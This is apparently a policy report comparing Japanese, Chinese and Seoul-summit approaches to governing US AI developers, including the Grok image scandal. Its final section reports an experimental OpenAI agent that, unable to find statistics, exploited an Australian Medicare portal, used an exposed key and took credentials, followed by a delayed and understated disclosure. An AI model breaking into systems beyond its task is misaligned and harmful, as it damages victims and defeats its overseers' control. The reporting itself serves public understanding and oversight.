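On 18 November 2026 a Cabinet Office working group proposed amending the Act, partly because, it said, some businesses had not cooperated with inquiries under Article 16. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案* (2026), a report that quotes the proposal closely but comes from a little-known Japanese news site, the group identified neither the companies nor the inquiries. Some of the companies may have been Japanese. The government's approach depends on publicity, but it did not use publicity against these companies, at least in this document.

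### Does Japan have leverage?

Supporters of Japan's approach argue that disapproval is a serious punishment there. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a law and policy scholar at Keio University who helped draft the business guidelines, told Transformer that Japanese companies often follow government instructions even when they aren't binding. Public anger has also forced at least one product off the market, a student's app that claimed to identify autism from photographs. Transformer suggests the same pressure could extend to foreign companies. OpenAI has published a paper citing forecasts that AI could add more than 100 trillion yen to Japan's economy, so it clearly wants to sell there.

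The argument is stronger for Japanese companies than for American ones. Yoshinaga attributes the obedience partly to culture and partly to the government's habit of inviting major organisations to help write the rules. A San Francisco company with a sales office in Tokyo shares less of that culture, and its investors and most of its customers are elsewhere. Kenji Kushida of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, expects Japan to build on global platforms because it has little choice. This makes Japan a valuable customer, but one that can't easily threaten to leave.

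Japanese customers may give the guidelines some indirect force. Clifford Chance advises that following them would count in directors' favour if an AI incident led to a dispute over whether they had done their duty. A Japanese bank's directors therefore have a reason to ask OpenAI or Anthropic for risk and safeguard documents before buying. Developers would probably respond as they do to Korea's rules on high-impact AI, by providing paperwork and settings for that customer.

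Japan would have leverage over safety practice if it could make a developer test more, delay a launch or train a model differently. Neither the Sora request nor the deepfake inquiry sought any of these, so they can't show that Japan would fail if it tried. The working group's proposal is better evidence because it concerns these risks, and its members concluded that they could not rely on companies to answer even an urgent request for information.

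### Japan's move towards penalties

The working group first met on 28 October 2026, and the government plans to amend the Act in the 2027 session of parliament. The group still opposes regulating the development or use of AI in general. It wants legal duties only for services that could contribute to cyberattacks or to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear terrorism, or that could behave in unexpected and seriously harmful ways. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), the group apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

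Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) describes the plan as it stood on 27 November. Providers of the most capable services would have to block answers that help with such attacks, and report serious harm or a concrete risk of it. If a provider did not comply, the government would recommend a correction, then order one if the provider ignored the recommendation without good reason. Only a provider that disobeyed the order, or refused to hand over a report, would face a penalty. The working group has not set the amount, though the newspaper Nikkei reported a possible maximum of 100 million yen, about 627,000 dollars. That is about 30 times the Korean maximum but far less than the cost of retraining a model, and the invented developer would earn it in 11 minutes.

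A service would fall under the rules if it were powerful enough and had enough users in Japan to pose a risk there. Services with no link to the country would be exempt, so a developer could keep its most dangerous model out of Japan and have no obligations to the government for it. Mythos 5.1 would have been exempt in September for this reason. The group has also left open whether officials could inspect a company's premises.

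On 11 November the group heard from six companies, and the two US developers whose submissions it published disagreed. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told it that voluntary measures were not enough, and supported binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also asked that a single evaluation and a single report be accepted in every country. Google warned against a rigid approach and against any duty that would apply before release, and wanted incident reports limited to cases such as serious damage that had occurred in Japan. The reported plan matches Google's position on duties before release, since it would not require companies to submit models for testing at that stage. It is closer to Anthropic's position on incident reports, because companies would have to report a concrete risk before any damage was done.

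### The Hiroshima Process reports

Anthropic also proposed that Japan accept a report under the Hiroshima Process as fulfilling part of any new legal duty. Japan began this process in 2023, when it chaired the G7. The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which covers assessing risks, securing models and being open about the models' limits. Japan's own guidelines draw on the code.

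The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Companies answer the same seven-part questionnaire on topics including how they identify risks, protect their models, handle incidents and mark AI-generated content. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Twenty organisations took part in the first round that April, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI.

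The American developers' reports contain little that a careful reader could not find on their websites. They mostly describe existing policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and give no new test results for particular models. A system card is more useful for judging how dangerous one model is. But each company answers the same questions in its report, so a reader can see which of them avoids a question, and a government without its own testers has a starting point. The reports would be more valuable if Japan adopted Anthropic's proposal, because officials could then demand an explanation for a false or empty answer.

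### What the companies promised in Seoul

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at a mostly virtual summit that the two countries hosted together. Sixteen companies signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Korea's Samsung and Naver and China's Zhipu. More joined later, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added them to the official list in February 2025, which brought the total to 20. The signatories made eight commitments:

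1. Assess the risks of a frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had reduced it, and monitor how close its models come to them.
3. Explain how they will keep risks below the thresholds, including by protecting the weights of unreleased models.
4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold, and in the extreme "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".
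5. Keep investing in their ability to do these things.
6. Assign staff and resources inside the company to carry out the commitments.
7. Tell the public how they are doing so, unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit.
8. Explain what part, if any, governments, researchers and the public play in assessing the risks.

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments agreed to publish a safety framework, setting out their thresholds and responses, before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

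Unlike most of the duties in Korea's AI Basic Act, these promises almost entirely concern safety practice. They cover training, testing, security and release for all users, and the fourth goes further than any duty that Korea has enacted or Japan has proposed. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. The text also encourages companies to seek advice from their home governments and share confidential details with them, which for the US developers means the US government. The promises give Britain and South Korea, which received them, no right to see the evidence.

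Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* that it had asked the British department then in charge of AI whether voluntary commitments were enough, given reports that three of four major developers had not yet provided the pre-release access to models they had agreed to at Bletchley. The department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

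### Who kept the promise to publish

METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by March 2025, a month after the deadline. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, although xAI had issued only a draft. It promised a final version within three months and published one in August. Eight of the 20 signatories, including IBM, Samsung and France's Mistral AI, had published nothing that METR counted. The companies most likely to build a dangerous model had mostly kept their promises, but those further behind often had not.

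In late 2025 Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, graded the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified when they would pause development.

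The low scores are partly due to the standard the researchers chose. Nuclear power stations are a demanding comparison for a young industry, and SaferAI would like companies to adopt its methods. The researchers also graded documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Their finding about pauses matters most here because it concerns a specific Seoul promise. If a company doesn't state when it would pause, outsiders can't tell when it should have paused.

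### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made its Gemini 2.5 Pro model available to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, its version of a system card. It told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. It published a card about three weeks later, which critics said gave little detail on safety tests. In August, 60 British parliamentarians, including the former defence secretary Des Browne, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports and to name its outside testers.

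Google told TIME that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined Gemini 2.5. The dispute was hard to settle because the Seoul text requires transparency but sets no deadline for each model. It also covers risk assessment before "deployment", and Google could argue that an experimental release didn't count. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument, since a model that anyone can use is equally dangerous whatever its label, but they could only publish a letter.

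When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a model card and a report on severe risks. These were the disclosures sought in the letter, but by then the EU's code of practice and a new California law also pushed developers towards such reports, so the letter's own effect is uncertain. Other companies had also launched models without a report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card because it did not consider the model a frontier one, and xAI launched Grok 4 that July but published a card only in August. Each company was applying its own idea of which releases needed a report, and the Seoul commitments appoint no one to judge those decisions.

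### Rewriting the frameworks

Developers can also change their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed and to announce any relaxation publicly.

Anthropic made the larger change in February 2026. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind the models' abilities. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February, dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, similar to the half-yearly reports that Anthropic later recommended to Japan.

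Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and the world is no safer. This is a serious argument, but a joint pledge was supposed to solve that problem. If all the leading developers promise to stop at a dangerous threshold, none of them has to stop alone. This works only if each company believes the others will keep the promise, and the Seoul commitments give them no reason to believe it, because nobody checks compliance or penalizes a breach. A pause that depends on the company's lead over its competitors is also hard to reconcile with the fourth commitment, under which a company would stop whenever it could not bring the risk below its threshold.

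The new policy may be more honest than the old one if Anthropic would never have paused alone. Outsiders also now get regular reports that they can criticise, but they have lost a public standard for judging the company just when it would have mattered.

### Did the pledges cause the frameworks?

Three leading developers had written frameworks before anyone signed in Seoul. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. The summit may have influenced the timing, but work on the document must have begun earlier. For these companies, the commitments mostly recorded what they were already doing. The British and Korean governments had in effect taken the companies' idea and asked the rest of the industry to adopt it.

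The pledge probably had more influence on the other companies. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their first frameworks in early February 2025, just before the French summit opened on the 10th, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. They might eventually have written frameworks anyway, as customers and lawmakers began to ask for them, but the deadline seems to have determined when they did. xAI published an unfinished draft, which suggests that a company could meet a summit deadline without having settled its policy.

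Publishing a framework does not prove that it affects decisions, but the best evidence that it can comes from companies that wrote theirs early. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a threshold for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's framework led it to strengthen the safeguards on GPT-6 Astra. Both companies had created their frameworks before Seoul, and neither limited the added protections to one country.

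The Seoul commitments may have had their largest effect through later laws. Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a civil penalty of up to 1 million dollars. A developer can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. But if it breaks the version in force, California can sue it, which neither Britain nor South Korea can do under the Seoul commitments.

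## Permission to serve the public: China's generative AI rules

China requires a company to pass a government check before it offers a chatbot to the mainland public, whereas Japan relies on a company's wish to protect its reputation. The Chinese state can also block a foreign service that breaks the rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. If US developers had Chinese business to lose, these rules would give Beijing more power over them than London, Seoul or Tokyo has.

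### What the 2023 measures require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the main rules, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), on 10 July 2023. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, has an English translation. The Measures took effect that August and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They apply to providers wherever they are based, including companies that supply their models through a programming interface.

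Article 2 exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) reads this as excluding research and internal applications. A developer can therefore train a very dangerous model and use it internally without any duty under the Measures.

Under Article 4, providers must uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and exclude content that incites subversion, separatism, terrorism or ethnic hatred, along with obscenity and false information. Providers are legally responsible for the output as its producers. When they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model (for instance by further training) and report the matter to the authorities.

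Other duties apply to training. Providers must use data and underlying models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it, and work to make their data more accurate and diverse. They must also write clear rules for the people who label training data, and take steps to prevent discrimination when designing the algorithm and choosing the data. As with the invented rule on virus data in the first section, a company with one worldwide model would find it hard to meet these duties for one country alone.

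Before launch, Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures do not define that phrase, but a chatbot that answers millions of people's questions, including questions about politics, is an obvious candidate. An earlier draft was broader and required an assessment from every provider that served the public, according to the US Library of Congress (2023).

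In practice, a provider tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before passing the case to Beijing. The CAC then publishes the names of the services it has cleared. Providers prepare using *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee that sets numerical pass marks. Reviewers check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. They put at least 1,000 test questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 percent of those on a list it should answer. The document requires a provider that builds on another company's model to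 use one the authorities have already cleared, so a Chinese company could not build a public chatbot on GPT or Claude.

After launch, officials can inspect a service and ask the provider to explain its training data and algorithms. Penalties come mainly from other laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law. Where those laws set no penalty, officials can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The accounting firm PwC notes that the final text dropped the fines proposed in the draft.

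A foreign company may have no office to inspect and no service that officials can order it to suspend. Article 20 deals with this by having the CAC notify other agencies, which take "technical measures" against the foreign service, such as blocking it. This requires neither the company's cooperation nor the collection of a fine. The state can also act through companies that distribute software. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. The store told the developers that they lacked a licence to operate in China, according to Han Kun.

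### Rules added since 2023

A US service entering China today would also have to meet several newer rules. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content with both a mark that people can notice and hidden data in the file that identifies the provider. Online platforms must check for the hidden data. If someone in Shanghai uses a virtual private network (VPN), which disguises a user's location, to reach an American image generator and posts the resulting picture on a Chinese site, the site has to check it, though the American company is unlikely to notice.

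China also amended its Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. A new article on AI promises state support for research and better monitoring of risks but places no detailed duty on developers. More importantly, the amendment raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures to stop banned content to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). This fine can apply to AI providers because the Interim Measures refer to the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

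The amendments also widened the law's reach abroad. An older clause covered foreigners who attacked China's critical infrastructure. The new one covers any foreign activity that endangers the country's cybersecurity, and it lets the authorities freeze property in serious cases. China's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 2025, also cover data processing abroad that harms China's national security or its citizens' rights. As worded, these clauses could cover a US developer whose agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese network, even if the developer had never served a Chinese customer. But to punish the developer, China would need to find property or staff within its reach.

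The newest rules, in force since 15 July 2026, cover AI services that imitate human personality, such as companion chatbots. The CAC's December 2025 draft would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to step in when a user became dependent on the service or talked about suicide. A company can meet duties like these in the product it sells in China.

### Severe risks or speech

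Most of these provisions protect the political order, consumers and personal rights. The Interim Measures do not require a developer to find out whether its model can help make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, to protect the weights from theft, or to limit what staff do with a model before release. The bans on content that promotes terrorism or endangers national security would cover some dangerous answers, but they apply only when the model is available to the mainland public.

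The 2024 security requirements come closer to the dangers that Britain's AISI tests for. Their general section advises developers to be careful with models that might deceive people or copy or change themselves, and to watch for the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The pass marks measure none of these dangers and rest instead on a list of 31 risks, chiefly political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and violations of personal rights. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and misuse in more depth, but it is advisory and carries no penalty.

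A US developer that complied with every binding rule might therefore change its model substantially without making it safer in the sense that concerns Britain. It would train the model to avoid certain political subjects, but it could skip the severe-risk tests it already runs at home.

### Who keeps the US developers out

China has long blocked ChatGPT, and OpenAI has never listed mainland China as a supported location. For a time, Chinese developers could still reach OpenAI's models through its API and build their own tools on them, as GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* describes. Ordinary users relied on VPNs or third-party apps, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI to further block access by mainland China, Hong Kong-based developers*.

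OpenAI closed most of this gap in 2024. In June it sent Chinese developers memos about what it called additional enforcement of an existing policy, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. The stricter blocking began on 9 July and also applied to North Korea, Iran and Russia, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). Two Chinese developers, Alibaba and Zhipu, immediately invited OpenAI's customers to switch to their models. GZERO Media found no US or Chinese government action that forced OpenAI to do this, and thought it was probably a precaution, given Washington's efforts to deny China any advantage in AI.

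Anthropic, which had never supported mainland China either, went further in September 2025. It barred companies anywhere that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese technology group, for example, could no longer buy access to Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services. One of its executives told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

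The other three developers were absent from the mainland before their chatbots existed. Google withdrew its search engine in 2010 after a cyberattack and a dispute over censorship, and it does not offer Gemini there. China has blocked Facebook and the service now called X since 2009. Meta is a partial exception because it published the weights of its Llama models, which Chinese engineers could download, leaving Beijing no service to block.

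### Why the threat of exclusion has little force

A block costs a company the profit it makes in the country. US developers make close to nothing in China, so the hypothetical developer from the first section would not spend even $2 million on labels to avoid one. A block can hurt a company that already has users in the country, as xAI did when some Asian governments briefly blocked Grok in early 2026. Failing the CAC's check would severely damage a Chinese developer with most of its customers at home.

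China can still offer access to its market as a reward for complying. Suppose the hypothetical developer could earn 200 million dollars a year there, but had to train a separate model for 300 million and spend 50 million on testing and upkeep. It would lose 150 million in the first year and have to pay for training again each time it replaced the model. If it could instead adapt its existing model with fine-tuning and filters for 40 million a year, it would gain 160 million a year. So the cost of complying does not fully explain why the US developers stay away.

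US developers have other reasons to stay out of China. Bradford's point about reputation applies strongly here, since a company that trained its model to follow Beijing's line would have to defend that choice to customers and staff elsewhere. Google built a prototype of a censored search engine for China, then abandoned the project in 2019 after protests by its employees. A developer would also have to explain its data and algorithms to Chinese inspectors, which conflicts with its efforts to keep rivals from copying its models. US limits on technology exports add a further risk. Making China's rules cheaper to follow would not remove these obstacles.

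### Products with a Chinese model inside

Apple is the clearest example of a US company that accepted China's conditions. It is not a frontier developer, but it rebuilt Apple Intelligence, its suite of AI features, on Google's Gemini models, according to The Straits Times' *Apple gets long-awaited approval for Alibaba-powered iPhone AI tools in China*. In China it uses Alibaba's Qwen models for part of the work. The CAC added Apple's service to its list on 15 July 2026. The industry ministry later cleared Alibaba's models, according to Engadget's *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, which relied on a newspaper that Alibaba owns.

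To meet conditions beyond the choice of model, Apple and its partner added restrictions, including a way for the Chinese authorities to check model updates, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *Apple встроит китайскую модель Qwen в Siri и другие функции Apple Intelligence* (2026). Apple first planned to launch in May 2025. It released a test version on 4 November 2026 and scheduled the general release for December, without the more advanced version of Siri it had presented earlier that year, according to China Daily's *Qwen-powered Apple AI to launch in China in December* (2026).

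Three people familiar with the work told Reuters that Apple also trained a language model specifically for China, with Alibaba's support (*Apple trains its own AI model for China market with Alibaba’s support*, The Indian Express). Unlike the invented developer, Apple apparently found it worthwhile to train a separate model for one country. China is the world's largest smartphone market, and Apple earns a significant share of its revenue there. The model may also have been cheap by frontier standards, since a model small enough to run on a phone costs far less to train than GPT or Gemini. Reuters could not establish what Apple's model would do alongside Qwen.

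Tesla made a similar choice without training a model. In 2025 its terms for Chinese drivers listed DeepSeek's model and ByteDance's Doubao as the models behind its voice assistant, while its American cars used Grok, made by another of Elon Musk's companies. Analysts quoted in *Apple rolls out beta update with Apple Intelligence for Chinese mainland market*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called partnerships with local model makers a practical path for foreign firms.

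Cloud computing has a similar arrangement, in which Chinese companies hold the licences and run the data centres. Sinnet and NWCD operate Amazon's cloud in mainland China and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's, both separate from the American companies' global networks. When OpenAI tightened its block in 2024, Microsoft said that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, in data centres outside China. A business that uses a model this way for its own work can rely on the exemption in Article 2, because it offers nothing to the public.

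Apple, Tesla and the cloud companies all confined their changes to China. No US frontier developer is known to have changed a model elsewhere to satisfy the CAC. If anything, the partnerships make such a change less likely, because a US company can enter the market with a Chinese model and leave the American one unchanged.

### Chinese models abroad

China's open-weight models have influenced US developers more than its regulators have. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI needed a different strategy on open source. That August, OpenAI published the weights of two language models, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. Deciding whether to release weights is part of safety practice, and before publishing them OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for biological and hacking tasks to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. The pressure to publish came from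 a rival's product, not from the Interim Measures, which do not require anyone to publish weights.

Competition can also loosen safety practice. The clause that lets OpenAI relax its framework when a competitor is less careful covers Chinese competitors too. President Trump gave a similar reason for doing little at home, saying in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the US lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But Chinese competition may also improve security. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers, and it described new defences, which help to protect the model everywhere.

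China's speech rules can affect AI products abroad through published model weights. Chinese developers that train models to avoid political subjects often publish the same models abroad, and foreign companies that build on them inherit this behavior. In February 2025 the US search company Perplexity fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions on these subjects and published the result, which shows that a company can remove one country's content rules from a finished model with little effort. The episode did not involve the models that US frontier developers train themselves.

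China's technical standards have had even less publicly visible effect. Other governments could copy them, and Chinese experts can argue for them in international standards bodies, as Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages. A US developer would then encounter them in a third country's law or a customer's contract. This would take years, and the parts on labels and data are the most likely to spread, because few governments outside China would adopt a test of socialist values.

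### The talks with Washington

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which otherwise use almost the same words. The quoted passages commit the two governments but place no duty on companies.

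Testing is the part that bears most directly on safety practice. Before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release. If American officials learned a better test from their Chinese counterparts, they could use it on US models, and Chinese expertise would affect safety practice through the US government. Developers would have some reason to accept a test from American officials that they would refuse from the CAC.

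At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent afterwards singled out an agreement that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. In the same interview, he said that US laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

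The incident channel may prove more useful to Beijing than any of its chatbot rules. If an American AI agent attacked a Chinese hospital, US officials could warn China only if they knew about the attack, and the developer would probably know first. To use the channel properly, the US government would need prompt reports from American developers. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

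## Investigations after harm: the Grok images and the Medicare breach

In January 2026, users in many countries made sexualised images of women and children with xAI's Grok. By September, when the United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website that held statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Governments responded to both cases mostly with powers they already had.

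### What harm at home adds

South Korea's and China's AI rules apply mainly to companies that offer a model or service there, but a company can also come under a country's law if its model causes harm there, even if it never offered the model to anyone in that country. If someone fires a gun across a border and kills a person, the country where the victim died can prosecute, and many states treat computer crime the same way. Australia's Criminal Code, for example, covers a person abroad who breaks into a computer if the results occur in Australia.

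Authorities can also act under existing law. Police can use the criminal law on child abuse images, an online safety regulator can question the platform that carried them, and a privacy regulator can ask what right a company had to process someone's photograph. Some governments can order internet providers to block a service within a day. Like any others, these powers are weaker against companies abroad, but a company has more reason to cooperate when the public is angry about a particular harm than when an official asks for a risk assessment.

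### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X, the social network that xAI had bought that March, gave its users a button for editing posted pictures with Grok. Many used it to undress the people in the pictures or put them in bikinis, and Grok published the results as public replies. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, studied a sample of 20,000 images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The total includes pictures of adults in swimwear, so it is not a count of illegal images.

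Authorities outside the EU acted within days of one another, under very different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Authority and legal basis | Action | Position in early February |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's IT ministry, under the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts | Gave X 72 hours to report what it had done | X had removed posts and accounts |
| 5 and 12 January | Britain's Ofcom, under the Online Safety Act | Demanded an explanation, then opened a formal investigation of X | Ofcom was gathering evidence |
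| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry, under a 2020 regulation on online services | Blocked Grok | Ministry restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator, under communications law | Blocked Grok after sending notices to X and xAI | Regulator restored access on 23 January |
| 14 January | South Korea's media regulator, under rules protecting minors online | Asked X for a plan to protect minors | The privacy regulator had begun a preliminary inquiry |
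| 15 January | Canada's privacy commissioner, under federal privacy law | Extended an existing investigation of X to xAI | Investigation open |
| 16 January | Japan's Cabinet Office, under the AI Promotion Act | Announced an inquiry and pressed X for better safeguards | The Act provides no penalty |
| Mid-January | The Philippines' cybercrime agency, under cybercrime and child protection law | Blocked Grok | Agency lifted the block after about a week |
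| 3 February | Britain's data protection regulator, under data protection law | Opened investigations of X and xAI | Investigations had just begun |

None of these authorities had fined X or xAI over the images by early February. The blocks produced quicker results, as Malaysia and Indonesia restored access only after the companies had promised further safeguards. Ofcom's case was bound to take longer because it had to establish whether X had assessed the risk of illegal images, taken suitable steps to prevent them and removed them quickly. The Online Safety Act covered X as a social network, but Ofcom concluded that the Act's treatment of chatbots prevented it from investigating the making of illegal images in the separate Grok app.

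On 9 January X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers, and the British prime minister's office objected that this turned the creation of unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user in any country. It also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear through Grok on X, but only in places where such pictures are illegal. Elon Musk wrote that day that Grok should follow the standard of American R-rated films when depicting imaginary adults, and that the standard elsewhere would vary with each country's law.

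The editing restriction was a change in safety practice, while the location block was local market conduct. X could have made both changes locally with a filter on finished pictures. For the invented developer from the first section, such a filter would cost 2 million dollars, while a block as long as Indonesia's would cost about 12 million. X instead restricted editing worldwide, probably in part because of anger in the US. California's attorney general announced an investigation of xAI the same day X made its second set of changes, and US senators had already asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Foreign regulators contributed to the worldwide change, but the timing doesn't show how much.

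Grok also often produced sexualised images of people without their consent after the changes. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain asked the chatbot to alter pictures of themselves and colleagues, and warned it that the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in a second round at the end of January. The sample was small, but a working safeguard would have blocked nearly all of these.

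### How an agent entered the Medicare portal

OpenAI trains its models to do research by giving them questions they are meant to answer from published statistics. In June 2026 it asked an experimental model how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. OpenAI did not intend to release this model and ran it without all the safeguards of its public products. The model had trouble finding the answer.

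Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the clearest chronology of what followed, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament in November. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the government agency Services Australia, and found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

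OpenAI said the model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened anyone's medical records. Australian officials said the portal was separate from the systems that handle individual claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

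OpenAI's review identified activity at three other Australian bodies. At the Victorian health department, its agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve survey statistics and configuration details. At the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used a public mapping tool that returned operational logs as well as data. The material agents took from the Institute of Health and Welfare appears to have been public already. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) described the Medicare breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

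### Ninety-seven days to disclosure

Nobody in Australia noticed the Medicare breach. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a US company that hosts AI models. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because that attack led it to search the records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.

OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the victim. At 2.42 am on 10 September, Australian time, it emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff saw the message the next afternoon during a routine check of the inbox and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, national cyber security officials and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam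 Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly.

The first notice also understated the breach. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but 18 days later it publicly listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Still, an agency relying on the email alone might not have changed its passwords and keys, which is one of the first things a victim needs to do.

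The tabled messages show worried government staff asking whether OpenAI would announce the breach before ministers were ready. OpenAI controlled the evidence and the timing of disclosure, and Australia could do little about either until the company chose to write to the government.

### The hearing of 6 October

OpenAI apologised in a post of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Australia's parliament had set up a joint committee on AI in August, before it knew of the breach, which gave the committee a reason to question the company. The committee could not make Altman attend, and he declined. He sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who flew from the United States to Sydney and opened with another apology.

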